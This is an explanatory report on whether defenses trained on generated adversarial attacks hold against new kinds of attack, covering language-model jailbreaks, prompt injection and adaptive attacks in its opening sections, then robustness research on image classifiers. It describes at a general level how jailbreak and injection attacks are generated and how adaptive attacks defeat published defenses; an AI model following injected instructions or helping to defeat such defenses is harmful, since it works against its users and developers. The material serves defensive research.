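# Whether Defenses Trained on Generated Attacks Hold Against New Kinds of Attack

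## What it means for a defense to hold against an unseen attack

An adversarial input is an input designed to make an AI system fail. The idea took hold in image recognition in the early 2010s, when researchers found that changes to a photograph too small for a person to notice could make a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) mislabel it. In a chatbot jailbreak, a user words a prompt so that the model produces something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in data that the model reads, such as an email, and the model follows them against its user's interest.

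Developers respond with adversarial training. They generate adversarial inputs, pair each with the correct behavior (such as the true label or a refusal), train the system on the pairs, and then generate new attacks against the trained system. This usually lowers the success rate of the attacks used in training. It is much less clear whether it also helps against attacks that nobody thought to include. Developers need to know because real attackers choose their methods after the defense is in place.

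### Where the attacks come from

The oldest way to produce attacks in bulk is to search for them with an algorithm. An attacker who can look inside a neural network can compute the gradient of its error with respect to the input, which gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that makes the error grow. They change the input in that direction, recompute the gradient, and repeat. Without that access, they can use random search, which tries random changes and keeps those that bring the system closer to failing. Gradients are harder to use on text because words are discrete and can't be changed by small amounts the way pixels can. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), GCG, a widely used gradient attack on language models, uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to tune a suffix of 20 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

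A language model can also generate the attacks. It writes a batch of prompts, the target answers them, and a scoring program rates how close each answer came to the forbidden one. The attacking model receives these ratings before it writes the next batch. In the reinforcement-learning version, the ratings are also used to update the attacking model's weights, which specializes it against that one target.

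People can also create attacks by hand, for pay or in competitions. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants. Attacking image classifiers by hand never made much sense, because algorithms that needed little compute beat any human. But they reported that expert humans still routinely outdid the algorithms at attacking language models.

The method used to generate attacks affects the training data. Token search tends to produce strings that look like noise, while language models and people write fluent stories and pretexts. A model trained on only one of these kinds of attack may learn little more than how to recognize it.

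### The training objective

Bai, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, trace adversarial training to 2014, when researchers first trained networks on a mixture of clean and adversarial images. A year later, another group generated the adversarial images during training with a one-step gradient method that needed little compute. Their networks could still be fooled by attacks that took several smaller steps.

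Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from the other end. They first wrote down exactly which attacks a network should resist, and then trained toward that goal:

$$W_{\theta}(x,y)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,W_{\theta}(x,y)\,]$$

In the first line, *x* is an input and *y* is its correct label, both drawn from 𝒟, the distribution of data that the system will meet. The attacker adds a change δ to the input, chosen from the set 𝒮 of allowed changes. The loss *L* grows as the model with parameters θ gets further from answering *y* on the altered input. The maximum, *W*, is the largest loss that an allowed change can cause. The second line averages *W* over the data (𝔼) and minimizes that average by choosing θ. For images, a common choice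 of 𝒮 lets every pixel change by at most a small amount, often 8 steps on a scale of 255.

If training drives this loss close to zero, then "no allowed attack will fool the network", as Mądry and colleagues put it. The allowed attacks are only those in 𝒮. Moving the pixels by 9 steps, tilting the picture or painting snow over it falls outside 𝒮, so the objective doesn't depend on how the model responds to these changes. The model may still cope with them as a by-product of training, but only an experiment can show whether it does.

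Even inside 𝒮, the guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory. The maximum over 𝒮 can't be computed exactly, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, which takes a gradient step and moves the result back into 𝒮 whenever it falls outside. They restarted the search from 100,000 random points around individual images and kept finding similar losses, so they conjectured that no attacker relying on gradients would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated worse points might exist. The loss also did not get near zero on harder data. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, their best network labeled only 46% of images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried.

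A chatbot user can type anything, so 𝒮 should contain every possible message, and no search covers that. Developers instead sample attacks of the kinds they know how to generate and train on those. The formula still describes this training, but 𝒮 has shrunk, without anyone declaring it, to whatever the generators happen to produce. Nasr and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the work on images. They argue that training on a fixed set of attacks fails quickly, and that optimizing new attacks during training gives real robustness only within the space of attacks it optimizes over.

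### Three degrees of "unseen"

An unseen attack is any attack that the developer did not train on. This broad category can be divided by threat model and attack family. A threat model is a statement of what the attacker can change and see, and what resources they can use. An attack family is a group of attacks that share a method and a threat model.

The unseen attack closest to the training data is a new example from a known family, such as a role-play jailbreak with different wording. A new search method under the same threat model is further away. For example, the developer trained on role-play, and the attacker runs a token search but still sends a single text message. Furthest away is a new threat model, in which the attacker can do something the developer assumed was impossible, such as hold a ten-turn conversation or hide a line in a document. The image literature often doesn't separate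 these kinds. When Bai and colleagues discuss unseen attacks, their examples include larger pixel limits and different measures of the size of a change, both of which alter 𝒮, the set of allowed perturbations.

A hypothetical example with invented figures shows how much the distinction can matter. A company trains its chatbot on thousands of single-message role-play jailbreaks written by a language model. Before and after training, it makes 200 attempts with each of three kinds of attack and records the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that get the forbidden answer.

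| Attack (invented figures) | Success before training | Success after training | Share of successes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New role-play prompts (known family) | 180 of 200 (90%) | 10 of 200 (5%) | 94% |
| Token search, one message (new method) | 180 of 200 (90%) | 110 of 200 (55%) | 39% |
| Pressure over ten turns (new threat model) | 180 of 200 (90%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 11% |

The company could truthfully announce that it had cut the success rate of role-play jailbreaks from 90% to 5%, but an attacker who switched to a long conversation would succeed four times out of five. Without the "before" column, the 55% for the token search wouldn't show whether the training helped, because the search might have succeeded just as often against the original chatbot.

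### Static tests and adaptive attacks

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, write the attack success rate of a model *M* on a set *B* of attacks as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(M;B)=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(g,p)\in B} J(g,\,M(p))$$

where *g* is a harmful goal, *p* is the prompt that dresses it up, *M*(*p*) is the model's answer, and *J* is a judge that returns 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it did not. The rate depends on *B* as much as on *M*. In a static test the evaluator fixes *B* without reference to the defense. In an adaptive attack the attacker searches for *p* against the defended system itself, so the set differs from one system to the next and cannot exist until the defense does.

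Researchers still use static testing. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (October 2026), Maple, Yucel and colleagues sent 264 harmful requests to each of eight models with public weights, first plainly and then wrapped in eleven known jailbreaks. The average share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers when the requests were wrapped. That could be real robustness or a fault in the scoring, but Maple and colleagues also raise the possibility that these models refuse whenever they detect a jailbreak's wrapping, whatever the request inside. Such a model would do well on this test but might do badly against an unfamiliar wrapping.

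Nasr and colleagues think static tests of defenses are worse than uninformative, because real attacks will always differ from the stored ones and a low attack success rate creates false confidence. When they tailored their own attacks to twelve published defenses, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. But Zhang and colleagues point out that such adaptive tests are a poor way to rank models, because they give different models different prompts and unequal budgets, and small changes in the setup can greatly change the result. And if an adaptive attack fails, the defense may be strong or the attacker may not have tried hard enough.

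### Two senses of "hold"

A defense can be said to hold if the attack fails however long the attacker keeps trying, or if the attack still works but takes the attacker more effort. Mądry and colleagues mention both aims when they write of training a model so that no adversarial examples exist, "or at least so that an adversary cannot find them easily".

A defense that still lets 5% of attempts succeed can only increase the number of attempts an attacker needs. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 64% after 20 tries and over 99% after 100. Independence is a strong assumption, since some requests may never work and others may work at once. On average, though, the invented company's 5% rate means about 20 attempts per success, compared with 1.1 for the untrained chatbot. Twenty attempts are easy for someone with a script but a lot for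 someone who risks losing their account at each failure.

An attacker who knows the options will also choose the one that takes the fewest attempts. In the invented table, that is the ten-turn conversation, at 1.25 attempts per success. Against this attacker, training raised that number only from 1.1 to 1.25.

Nasr and colleagues use the stricter standard. They give the attacker ample computing power and ask whether the defense breaks, however hard that is. They don't consider a defense secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of ordinary hardware can break it in a day. They still say filters that failed against their attacks are worth having, because they stop unsophisticated attackers. So two people can agree on a defense's test results but disagree about whether it held, if they use different standards.

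### Why the answer matters, and the two claims

A fixed test becomes less useful once its prompts are public, because developers can train on them and raise their scores without making their models more robust. Maple and colleagues keep their attack set secret partly for this reason. Zhang and colleagues propose renewing the test instead. They ran eight existing attack methods, kept the prompts that worked on several of four small models, and suggest repeating the process whenever the set becomes outdated. Their most effective single-turn set succeeded 81.8% of the time on models not used to build it, compared with 18.4% for the plain requests in HarmBench, the collection they started from.

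Renewing the prompts deals with memorization, but it helps less if every new batch comes from the same eight methods, because each batch then contains only new examples from known families. New methods have to be added too, and Zhang and colleagues built their process to accept them. A developer's gain from training on each batch before the next arrives depends on how far robustness to one family carries over to others.

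AI agents as well as people now act on these scores. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten kinds of failure in small models, including jailbreaks and prompt injection. An agent proposes a training method, trains for about 30 minutes on one GPU, gets a score and tries again, for up to 48 hours. The score combines three to five benchmarks by geometric mean, so a method must improve every one of them to score above zero.

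For jailbreaks, the agents worked against adversarial suffixes, role-play personas and reworded requests, while the researchers held back a benchmark with a jailbreak family the agents had not seen. The top method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures. Agents that optimized a single benchmark found nothing that generalized. This is decent evidence that variety in training helps, but the jailbreak result concerns a new attack method under much the same threat model. Chen and colleagues also required every held-out benchmark to probe the same mechanism as the training ones, and they describe their benchmarks as static and as proxies for misbehavior in deployment.

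The stricter of two claims about unseen attacks is that training helps only against the trained family, and that the defended system fails about as often as the undefended one against anything else. Bai and colleagues come close to this claim when they write that other types of attack can easily get around adversarially trained models. The milder claim is that gains shrink with distance from the training data but do not vanish. The invented table follows the milder claim; under the stricter one, its last two rows would still show 90% after training. Research on image classifiers gives the milder claim some early support. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) found that training against one kind of pixel change also helped against distortions left out of training, but that increasing the strength of that training beyond a certain point lost part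 of the gain.

The milder claim is weakened by the lack of an agreed measure of distance, since the three degrees give only a rough order. Raising a pixel limit from 8 to 9 technically creates a new threat model, though probably a harmless one, while a new search method under the old threat model might defeat the defense completely. It is also too easy to call an attack distant after it has succeeded. A fair test requires defining near and far before anyone runs the attacks, and running the same attacks with the same effort on the system as it was before defensive training.

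## Image classifiers trained against one kind of distortion

Image classifiers were the first systems used to test whether adversarial training carries over to unseen attacks. They are also the easiest to test, because a developer can define the set of allowed changes, 𝒮, with a formula, and a researcher can attack the trained network with changes outside 𝒮. Researchers ran most of these experiments between 2017 and 2024.

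### Two ways to limit a change

A computer stores a color photograph as a list of numbers. A picture from CIFAR-10 has 32 by 32 pixels with three color values each, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The attacker's change δ is a second list of 3,072 numbers to add to the first. Two measures of its size dominate the research:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

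The L∞ size (pronounced "L-infinity") is the largest change to any one number. The L2 size is the straight-line length of the whole change, which combines the changes to all the numbers. Under an L∞ limit of 8 steps out of 255, the attacker can move every number by up to 8 steps. Under an L2 limit of 1, with the numbers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the attacker could move all 3,072 numbers by about 4.6 steps each, or ten of them by about 80 steps each.

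Each limit allows some changes that the other forbids. Moving every number by 8 steps stays within the L∞ limit, but its L2 size is about 1.74, which is over the limit of 1. Moving ten numbers by 80 steps stays within the L2 limit but is ten times what the L∞ limit allows. A network trained under one limit therefore faces a new threat model when attacked under the other, even though a person would see both kinds of change as faint noise or not notice them.

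### Projected gradient descent, step by step

Adversarial training requires finding the worst change in 𝒮 for each picture, which Mądry and colleagues approximate with projected gradient descent. Under an L∞ limit of 8, the search works as follows.

1. Add a random number between −8 and 8 to every value in the picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the network's error with respect to every value.
3. Move every value by a fixed step in whichever direction raises the error, however large or small its gradient is.
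4. Pull any value that has strayed more than 8 from the original back to the edge of the allowed range. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from the second step.

In symbols, with step size α and Π for the projection,

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and his co-workers used seven steps of size 2. Suppose one value in a photograph is 100. The attack may move it anywhere from 92 to 108, and the random start puts it at 97. If the gradient is positive at every step, the value goes to 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107. The sixth step would take it to 109, but the projection returns it to 108, where it stays. The other 3,071 values move at the same time. Because each value's best direction depends on the other values, several small steps usually produce a picture with a higher loss than one big step does.

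Each training update takes eight gradient computations instead of one, seven to build the attack and one to learn from the altered image. Each time an image repeats, the attack is different because the weights and random start have changed. For an L2 limit, the search follows the gradient itself instead of only its signs, and the projection shortens δ whenever its length exceeds the limit.

Within a single threat model, a defense's robustness depends heavily on the quality of the search used to generate its training attacks. Networks trained on one-step attacks fail against longer searches. Mądry and colleagues found that this happens because, when the distortion limit is large, the network overfits to the narrow set of pictures that one step produces. Their network trained on a seven-step attack did much better against searches it had not been trained on. It correctly labeled 87.3% of unaltered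 CIFAR-10 test pictures, 50.0% under the seven-step attack, and only about four points fewer under a 20-step search.

A network trained under L∞ limits on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, also seemed to resist L2 changes large enough to confuse a person. Most of this apparent resistance disappeared when Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, attacked a network of the same design with methods that need no gradients. Against L2 changes of size 2, the network labeled 11.3% of digits correctly, compared with 8.5% for a network with no adversarial training.

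An MNIST classifier trained against L∞ attacks can appear to resist L2 attacks because of its first layer. Most MNIST pixels are pure black, with the value zero, and the first layer learns to ignore any value below a threshold. An L∞ attacker can't push a black pixel over that threshold. An L2 attacker can, but small changes to a black pixel don't affect the output, so a gradient search can't detect that a larger change would work. Researchers call this gradient masking. Because of it, a high score against an unseen attack may only show that the attack's search got stuck.

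### One network against four attacks

The clearest figures for a single network come from Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. They trained copies of one network design, ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10, each against a different kind of attack, and then attacked every copy in every way. For the L∞ attacks (limit 8 out of 255) and the L2 attacks (limit 1) they used AutoAttack, a combination of four strong searches, one of which needs no gradients. The spatial attack shifts pixels by tiny distances, so that outlines bend slightly. The recoloring attack alters the picture's colors. The networks labeled these percentages of test photographs correctly:

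| Trained against | No attack | L∞ | L2 | Spatial | Recoloring | Attacker picks the worst of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| L∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 |
| L2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 |
| Spatial | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 | 5.1 | 0.0 |
| Recoloring | 93.4 | 8.5 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 0.0 |

Out of 100 photographs, the network trained against L∞ attacks classifies about 87 correctly with no attack, 49 under the attack it trained on, 19 under an L2 attack and 5 under the spatial attack. A network without this training gets none right under any of the three attacks. The training therefore gave some protection against L2, though well under half as much as against L∞, and almost none against the spatial attack. The weak spatial result is understandable, because moving a dark outline by a fraction of a pixel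 can change the values along it by far more than the 8 steps the L∞ attack allows, while the picture looks the same.

The recoloring column shows the opposite result. The network trained against L∞ scored 54.5% against recoloring, higher than its score against the L∞ attack itself. Recoloring tends to change many values by moderate amounts, so it may resemble an L∞ attack, or it may be a weaker attack.

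How much robustness carries over from one attack to another also depends on the direction. The network trained against L2 attacks kept 39.5% accuracy under L∞ attacks, not far from the 49.0% of the network trained against L∞. The L∞ network kept only 19.2% under L2 attacks, compared with 47.8% for the L2 network. The distance between two attacks can't explain this difference by itself, because it should reduce robustness about equally both ways. Training against the spatial attack was useless against both L2 and L∞. An attacker who can choose among the four attacks for each photograph fools every network in the table at least 96% of the time.

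### ImageNet-UA

Four attacks at one size each is a limited test, because a network may look robust to a weak version of an attack and fail against a stronger one. Kang and colleagues found this when they tried an elastic attack, which warps the picture, on a network trained against L2 attacks. Their benchmark, ImageNet-UA (for "unforeseen attacks"), runs each attack at six sizes. They trained 48 models against eight kinds of attack on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

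Three of the attacks, L∞, L2 and L1, limit the largest or total change to the pixel values. L1 adds up the absolute changes. The fourth is the elastic attack, and the other four were new. One changes the picture in the compressed form that a JPEG file uses. Two others add fog or snowflakes and adjust the fog's thickness or the flakes' intensity to cause errors. The last covers the picture with Gabor noise, a pattern of small stripes.

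A score for each attack *A* compares the tested model *M* with specialists:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

Acc is the model's accuracy under the attack at size ε_k. ATA is the best accuracy that any model reached at that size after training against *A* itself. A score of 100 therefore means that the model does as well as one that knew the attack in advance. If its accuracies over the six sizes add up to 120 points and the specialists' add up to 300, it scores 40. The division matters because fog and L∞ noise aren't equally hard to resist. The overall score averages the six attacks that the benchmark holds back from training:

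$$\mathrm{mUAR}=\tfrac{1}{6}\big[\mathrm{UAR}(L_1)+\mathrm{UAR}(\text{Elastic})+\mathrm{UAR}(\text{JPEG})+\mathrm{UAR}(\text{Fog})+\mathrm{UAR}(\text{Snow})+\mathrm{UAR}(\text{Gabor})\big]$$

The June 2020 version of the paper reports these results, among others:

| Trained against | Distortion size in training | Accuracy with no attack (%) | L∞ score | Unforeseen score (mUAR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
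| Nothing | – | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞ | 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| L∞ | 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞ | 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L∞ | 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞ | 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2 | 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L∞ and L2 | 16 and 4,800 | 68.4 | 81.5 | 50.9 |

(On pictures of this size, an L2 length of 2,400 is about 6 steps on every value.)

Training against L∞ raised both scores up to a distortion size of 4. From 4 to 32, the L∞ score rose from 72.1 to 88.1 while the unforeseen score fell from 42.3 to 31.8. A developer who tested only with L∞ attacks would have seen almost steady progress and missed this decline. Kang and colleagues conclude that heavy training fits the network to L∞ distortions at the expense of others. The heavily trained models also became less accurate on untouched pictures, but that probably doesn't explain the decline, because the model trained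 on L2 at size 4,800 was even less accurate on those pictures (68.3%) and still scored 50.5 on unforeseen attacks.

In tests by Kang and his co-workers, training image classifiers against L∞ or L2 distortions also gave some protection against other kinds of attack, though they summed up the defenses as offering little robustness to unforeseen attacks. All 17 models they list as trained against L∞, L2 or both scored at least 27.1, compared with 14.0 for the model without such training. L2 training improved results against every held-back attack except fog, including warping, snow and stripes, which look nothing like L2 noise. The best model still reached only about half the score that training directly on each attack would have given. These scores may slightly overstate the models' robustness, because the test attacks had to force one randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than forcing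 any mistake.

These scores come from an older version of the benchmark. In a 2023 revision of the paper, which circulates as *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen* (2019), ImageNet-UA has nineteen attacks outside the L∞, L2 and L1 type, eighteen of them new, and a different score called UA2, so its results are not comparable with the 2020 ones. The revised abstract, under the title *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks*, also gives a milder verdict, reporting a range of defense strategies that help close the gap.

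### Why resisting one distortion can mean giving in to another

Perhaps the networks failed on other distortions only because nobody trained them on those. Tramèr and Boneh show that the problem can go deeper: in some data, any rule that resists one kind of change must give in to another. They use an artificial task with two classes, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, equally common. Each input has one strong feature and *d* weak ones:

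$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p_0\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal{N}(y\eta,1),\quad \eta=\alpha/\sqrt{d}$$

The strong feature is large and usually right. Each weak feature is almost pure noise, with an average shifted very slightly toward the correct class, but there are so many that their sum is reliable. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, α is 2 and *p*₀ is 95%. Each weak feature then averages 0.02 toward the correct class, and their sum averages 200 in the same direction, with a standard deviation of 100.

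An L∞ attacker who may move every feature by 0.04 can reverse the lean of all the weak ones at once but can't do anything serious to the strong one. An L1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1 but can only move the sum from about 200 to 198. The accuracy of the two obvious rules follows by arithmetic:

| Rule (invented parameters) | No attack | L∞ attack | L1 attack |
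|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Trust the sum of the weak features | 98% | 2% | 98% |

Each rule averages at most 50% accuracy over the two attacks. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no rule can do better, and always answering +1 also gets 50%. After the L∞ attack, an input of class +1 has a strong feature that is mostly +1 and weak features that lean toward −1. After the L1 attack, an input of class −1 has exactly the same distribution, because its strong feature has been flipped to mostly +1 while its weak features still lean toward −1. Since the two inputs have opposite labels, any accuracy a classifier gains on one is lost on the other.

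A similar result holds for L∞ noise and small rotations or shifts. If the features form a grid, shifting the picture moves the strong feature to a position that held a weak one, so a classifier that relies on the strong feature's old position misses it. A classifier can resist shifts by ignoring every position where the strong feature could land, but then it relies on the weak features, which L∞ noise can reverse. As the number of possible positions grows, the average error again approaches one half. A shift of up to 3 pixels in each direction gives 49 possible positions.

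Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that their artificial distribution is much simpler than real data. On the photographs in CIFAR-10, they found a much milder trade-off. A network trained on L∞ alone got 71.0% against L∞ attacks (with a limit of 4 out of 255, half the usual one), and one trained on L1 alone got 66.2% against L1. With no trade-off, one network could at best reach 66.2% against an attacker who picks the worse of the two attacks for each picture. Their best jointly trained network reached 61.1%, about 5 points lower, whereas the trade-off in the artificial task would make joint robustness worthless.

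Some of the robustness lost by training one network on both kinds of distortion may be due to the training method. When a CIFAR-10 picture is rotated or shifted, black pixels fill the corners, so a simple program could detect them and send those pictures to a network trained on rotations and the rest to one trained on L∞ attacks. Tramèr and Boneh point out that this combination would have the best possible average robustness, and that their jointly trained networks did not learn it.

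### A bound on what carries over

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, ask a related question. If a network does well against the trained threat model *S*, how much worse can it do against a larger one, *T*, that includes *S*? They split the network into two parts. The first part, *h*, turns a picture into a list of features, and the second, *g*, turns the features into label scores. Then they measure how far the attacker can move the features:

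$$\mathcal{V}(h,T)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\ \max_{x_1,x_2\in T(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2$$

Here *T*(*x*) is the set of all pictures that the attacker can make from *x*. The quantity, which they call variation, is the distance between the two most different sets of features that the attacker can produce, averaged over the data. The bound is

$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\ \le\ \rho\,\sigma\,\mathcal{V}(h,T)$$

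where *L*_T and *L*_S are the average worst-case losses under the two threat models, σ limits how fast the label scores change when the features change, and ρ limits how fast the loss changes with the scores. The reasoning is short. The worst picture in *S*(*x*) and the worst one in *T*(*x*) both lie in *T*(*x*), so their features can differ by no more than the maximum in the definition. Multiplying by σ and then by ρ turns the difference in features into a difference in loss. With ρ = 1, σ = 2 and a variation of 0.05, the loss under the unforeseen attack can be at most 0.1 higher.

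In Tramèr and Boneh's artificial task, a network that relies on the strong feature has features that barely change under L∞ attacks, because the attacker can move the strong feature by only 0.04. Once *T* also includes L1 changes, the strong feature can move by 2, the bound becomes loose, and the network fails. Training against L∞ did not penalize relying on a feature that other attackers can flip.

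The bound depends on *T*, the threat model the developer doesn't know. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that a function ties the variation under *T* to the variation under *S*, which the developer can measure. If such a function exists and isn't too steep, reducing the variation under *S* also reduces the variation under *T*. They add the variation under *S* as a penalty in training and report that this can improve robustness to unforeseen attacks on three image datasets. But the method relies heavily on this assumption, and nothing guarantees that features that hold steady under faint noise will also hold steady under fog. The bound also doesn't rule out a network with large variation doing well by luck.

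### Training against several kinds at once

An obvious response is to train against more kinds of attack. Tramèr and Boneh tried two strategies. Both generate an attack of every kind for each picture, but one trains only on the most damaging attack and the other trains on all of them. Training takes longer with each added kind, since each needs its own search.

Laidlaw and colleagues ran the same strategies with their four attacks on CIFAR-10. A network trained on L∞ attacks alone had 1.0% accuracy against an attacker who picks among the four. Training on the worst attack each time raised this to 21.4% but lowered accuracy against L∞ attacks from 49.0% to 25.7%. Picking one kind of attack at random for each training step takes less computation, but it reached 0.7% against the attacker who picks among the four, no better than training on L∞ alone.

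On ImageNet-UA, training against L∞ and L2 together used twice as much computing power as training against L2 alone, but raised the score on unforeseen attacks only from 50.7 to 50.9. Combining L∞ with L1 or with the elastic attack also did poorly.

A network trained on several kinds of attack can still be vulnerable to mixtures of them. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on both L∞ noise and rotations, then attacked it with part of a rotation followed by part of the noise, keeping the combined budget the same. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 65.7%, when the attacker had to choose one or the other, to 56.0%. On MNIST it fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixing L∞ with L1 made much less difference (61.1% to 58.0%), and they prove that it makes none for a simple linear classifier.

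### Training against whatever a person wouldn't notice

The alternative is to stop listing attacks and describe what they have in common. Most of them aim for a picture that fools the network and still looks the same to a person. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore replaced the L∞ limit with a limit on how different two pictures look. Nobody can put a human inside the training loop, so they used a stand-in called LPIPS. It feeds both pictures through a neural network, scales the activity of each layer to a common size, joins the layers into one long list φ, and takes the distance between the lists:

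$$d(x_1,x_2)=\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2$$

The training objective stays the same except that the attacker may now use any picture within a distance ε of the original by this measure. The search for the worst picture is harder because the limit depends on a neural network. Training uses a fast approximation that tries to maximize the classifier's error minus a penalty for any distance beyond the limit.

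A crowdsourced experiment tested how well LPIPS distance matches human perception. Participants saw a photograph for one second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and then the altered version, and said whether the two were the same. Across about 14,000 answers covering seven kinds of attack, LPIPS distance (computed with AlexNet) had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed the change. L2 distance did much worse. It can differ greatly between changes that people find equally visible, so an L2 limit large enough to include spatial attacks would also allow obvious noise.

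They called this method perceptual adversarial training and tested two versions. One measures distance with the network being trained, and the other uses AlexNet. The table compares their CIFAR-10 results, in percent, with those of the earlier methods. The last column shows results against a stronger perceptual attack that they built for testing.

| Trained against | No attack | L∞ | L2 | Spatial | Recoloring | Worst of the four | Perceptual attack |
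|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| All four, worst each time | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| Perceptual, own network | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
| Perceptual, AlexNet | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

Perceptual training did as well against the four attacks as training on all four, in a quarter of the time and without using any of them. Against the spatial and recoloring attacks, it did better than networks trained specifically on those attacks. On the 100-class ImageNet subset, with a JPEG attack added, the better perceptual version classified 32.5% of images correctly against an attacker who picks the worst of the five attacks, compared with 12.3% for L2 training and 0.5% for L∞ training. However, perceptual training was less accurate than L∞ training against L∞ attacks, and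 in the AlexNet version, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 94.8% to 71.6%.

The network had not trained on these attacks, but Dai and colleagues question how unseen they were, because the perceptual attack is the strongest in the test and covers much of the others. The data of Laidlaw and colleagues support this objection, since nearly every picture that an L2 or spatial attack could use to fool a network was also vulnerable to the perceptual attack. So perceptual training succeeded largely by making 𝒮 bigger and better shaped, which gives no reason to expect robustness to changes that a person can see, such as a bright sticker on a stop sign. This fits what Nasr and colleagues concluded about image defenses in 2025.

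The perceptual networks are the most robust in the table, but they are still far from secure. In the last column, they classified only 2.1% to 9.8% of images correctly under the kind of attack they were trained to resist.

### Cleaning the picture first

Some of the best later figures come from defenses that depend much less on generated attacks. As early as 2020, Kang and colleagues found that AugMix, a training method that uses no attacks and instead mixes random, harmless alterations into the pictures, raised an ordinary network's unforeseen score from 13.2 to 23.2. That score is much lower than the 50.7 from L2 training, but AugMix also slightly raised accuracy on untouched pictures.

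Purification uses a generative model, which has learned what ordinary pictures look like, to rebuild each input before the classifier sees it, to try to remove the attacker's change. In *Adversarial Training on Purification*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) add random noise to the picture, blank out random patches and have the generative model fill them in. They also train the generative model on one-step L∞ attacks so that the classifier labels the rebuilt pictures correctly. They do not change the classifier.

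Lin and colleagues compared their method with CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-50, the first of which are 49.0% against L∞ attacks, 19.2% against L2 and 4.8% against the spatial attack. Their method scored 71.2%, 73.4% and 56.4% on the same attacks, and 89.1% on untouched pictures. If those numbers hold, most of the gap between trained and unseen attacks has gone. But DiffPure, a 2022 purifier whose generative model never trained on attacks, scored 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0%. Lin and colleagues tested on 512 randomly chosen pictures, which leaves a standard error of about 2 points on each figure, so the two methods are hard to tell apart. In this comparison, training on attacks adds very little to the robustness gained by cleaning the picture.

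Another experiment tested a weaker purifier with a larger classifier, before and after training the purifier on one-step attacks. The training clearly helped. Accuracy rose from 59.57% to 72.85% against L∞ attacks, and from 63.69% to 80.47% against L2 attacks with a limit of 0.5. The gain was larger for L2 attacks, which were left out of training. The purifier may have learned something general about which reconstructions the classifier misclassifies.

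Random noise and a large generative model also make a defense difficult to attack, and the MNIST networks showed that a difficult search can be mistaken for robustness. An attacker has to average the gradient over many random draws, and often can't compute it exactly through the purifier. Lin and colleagues averaged over draws, but in some of their other tests they approximated the gradient as if the purifier passed the picture through unchanged. A better approximation might lower their figures.

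## Go programs trained against a known losing pattern

In Go, both players may only make legal moves, so the set of allowed attacks, 𝒮, is the same before and after the defender trains. An attack can't succeed by breaking a limit the defender assumed, as it can against an image classifier. Experiments on Go programs, most of them run between 2022 and 2024, therefore test the two nearer kinds of unseen attack: new examples from a known family, and new methods under an old threat model.

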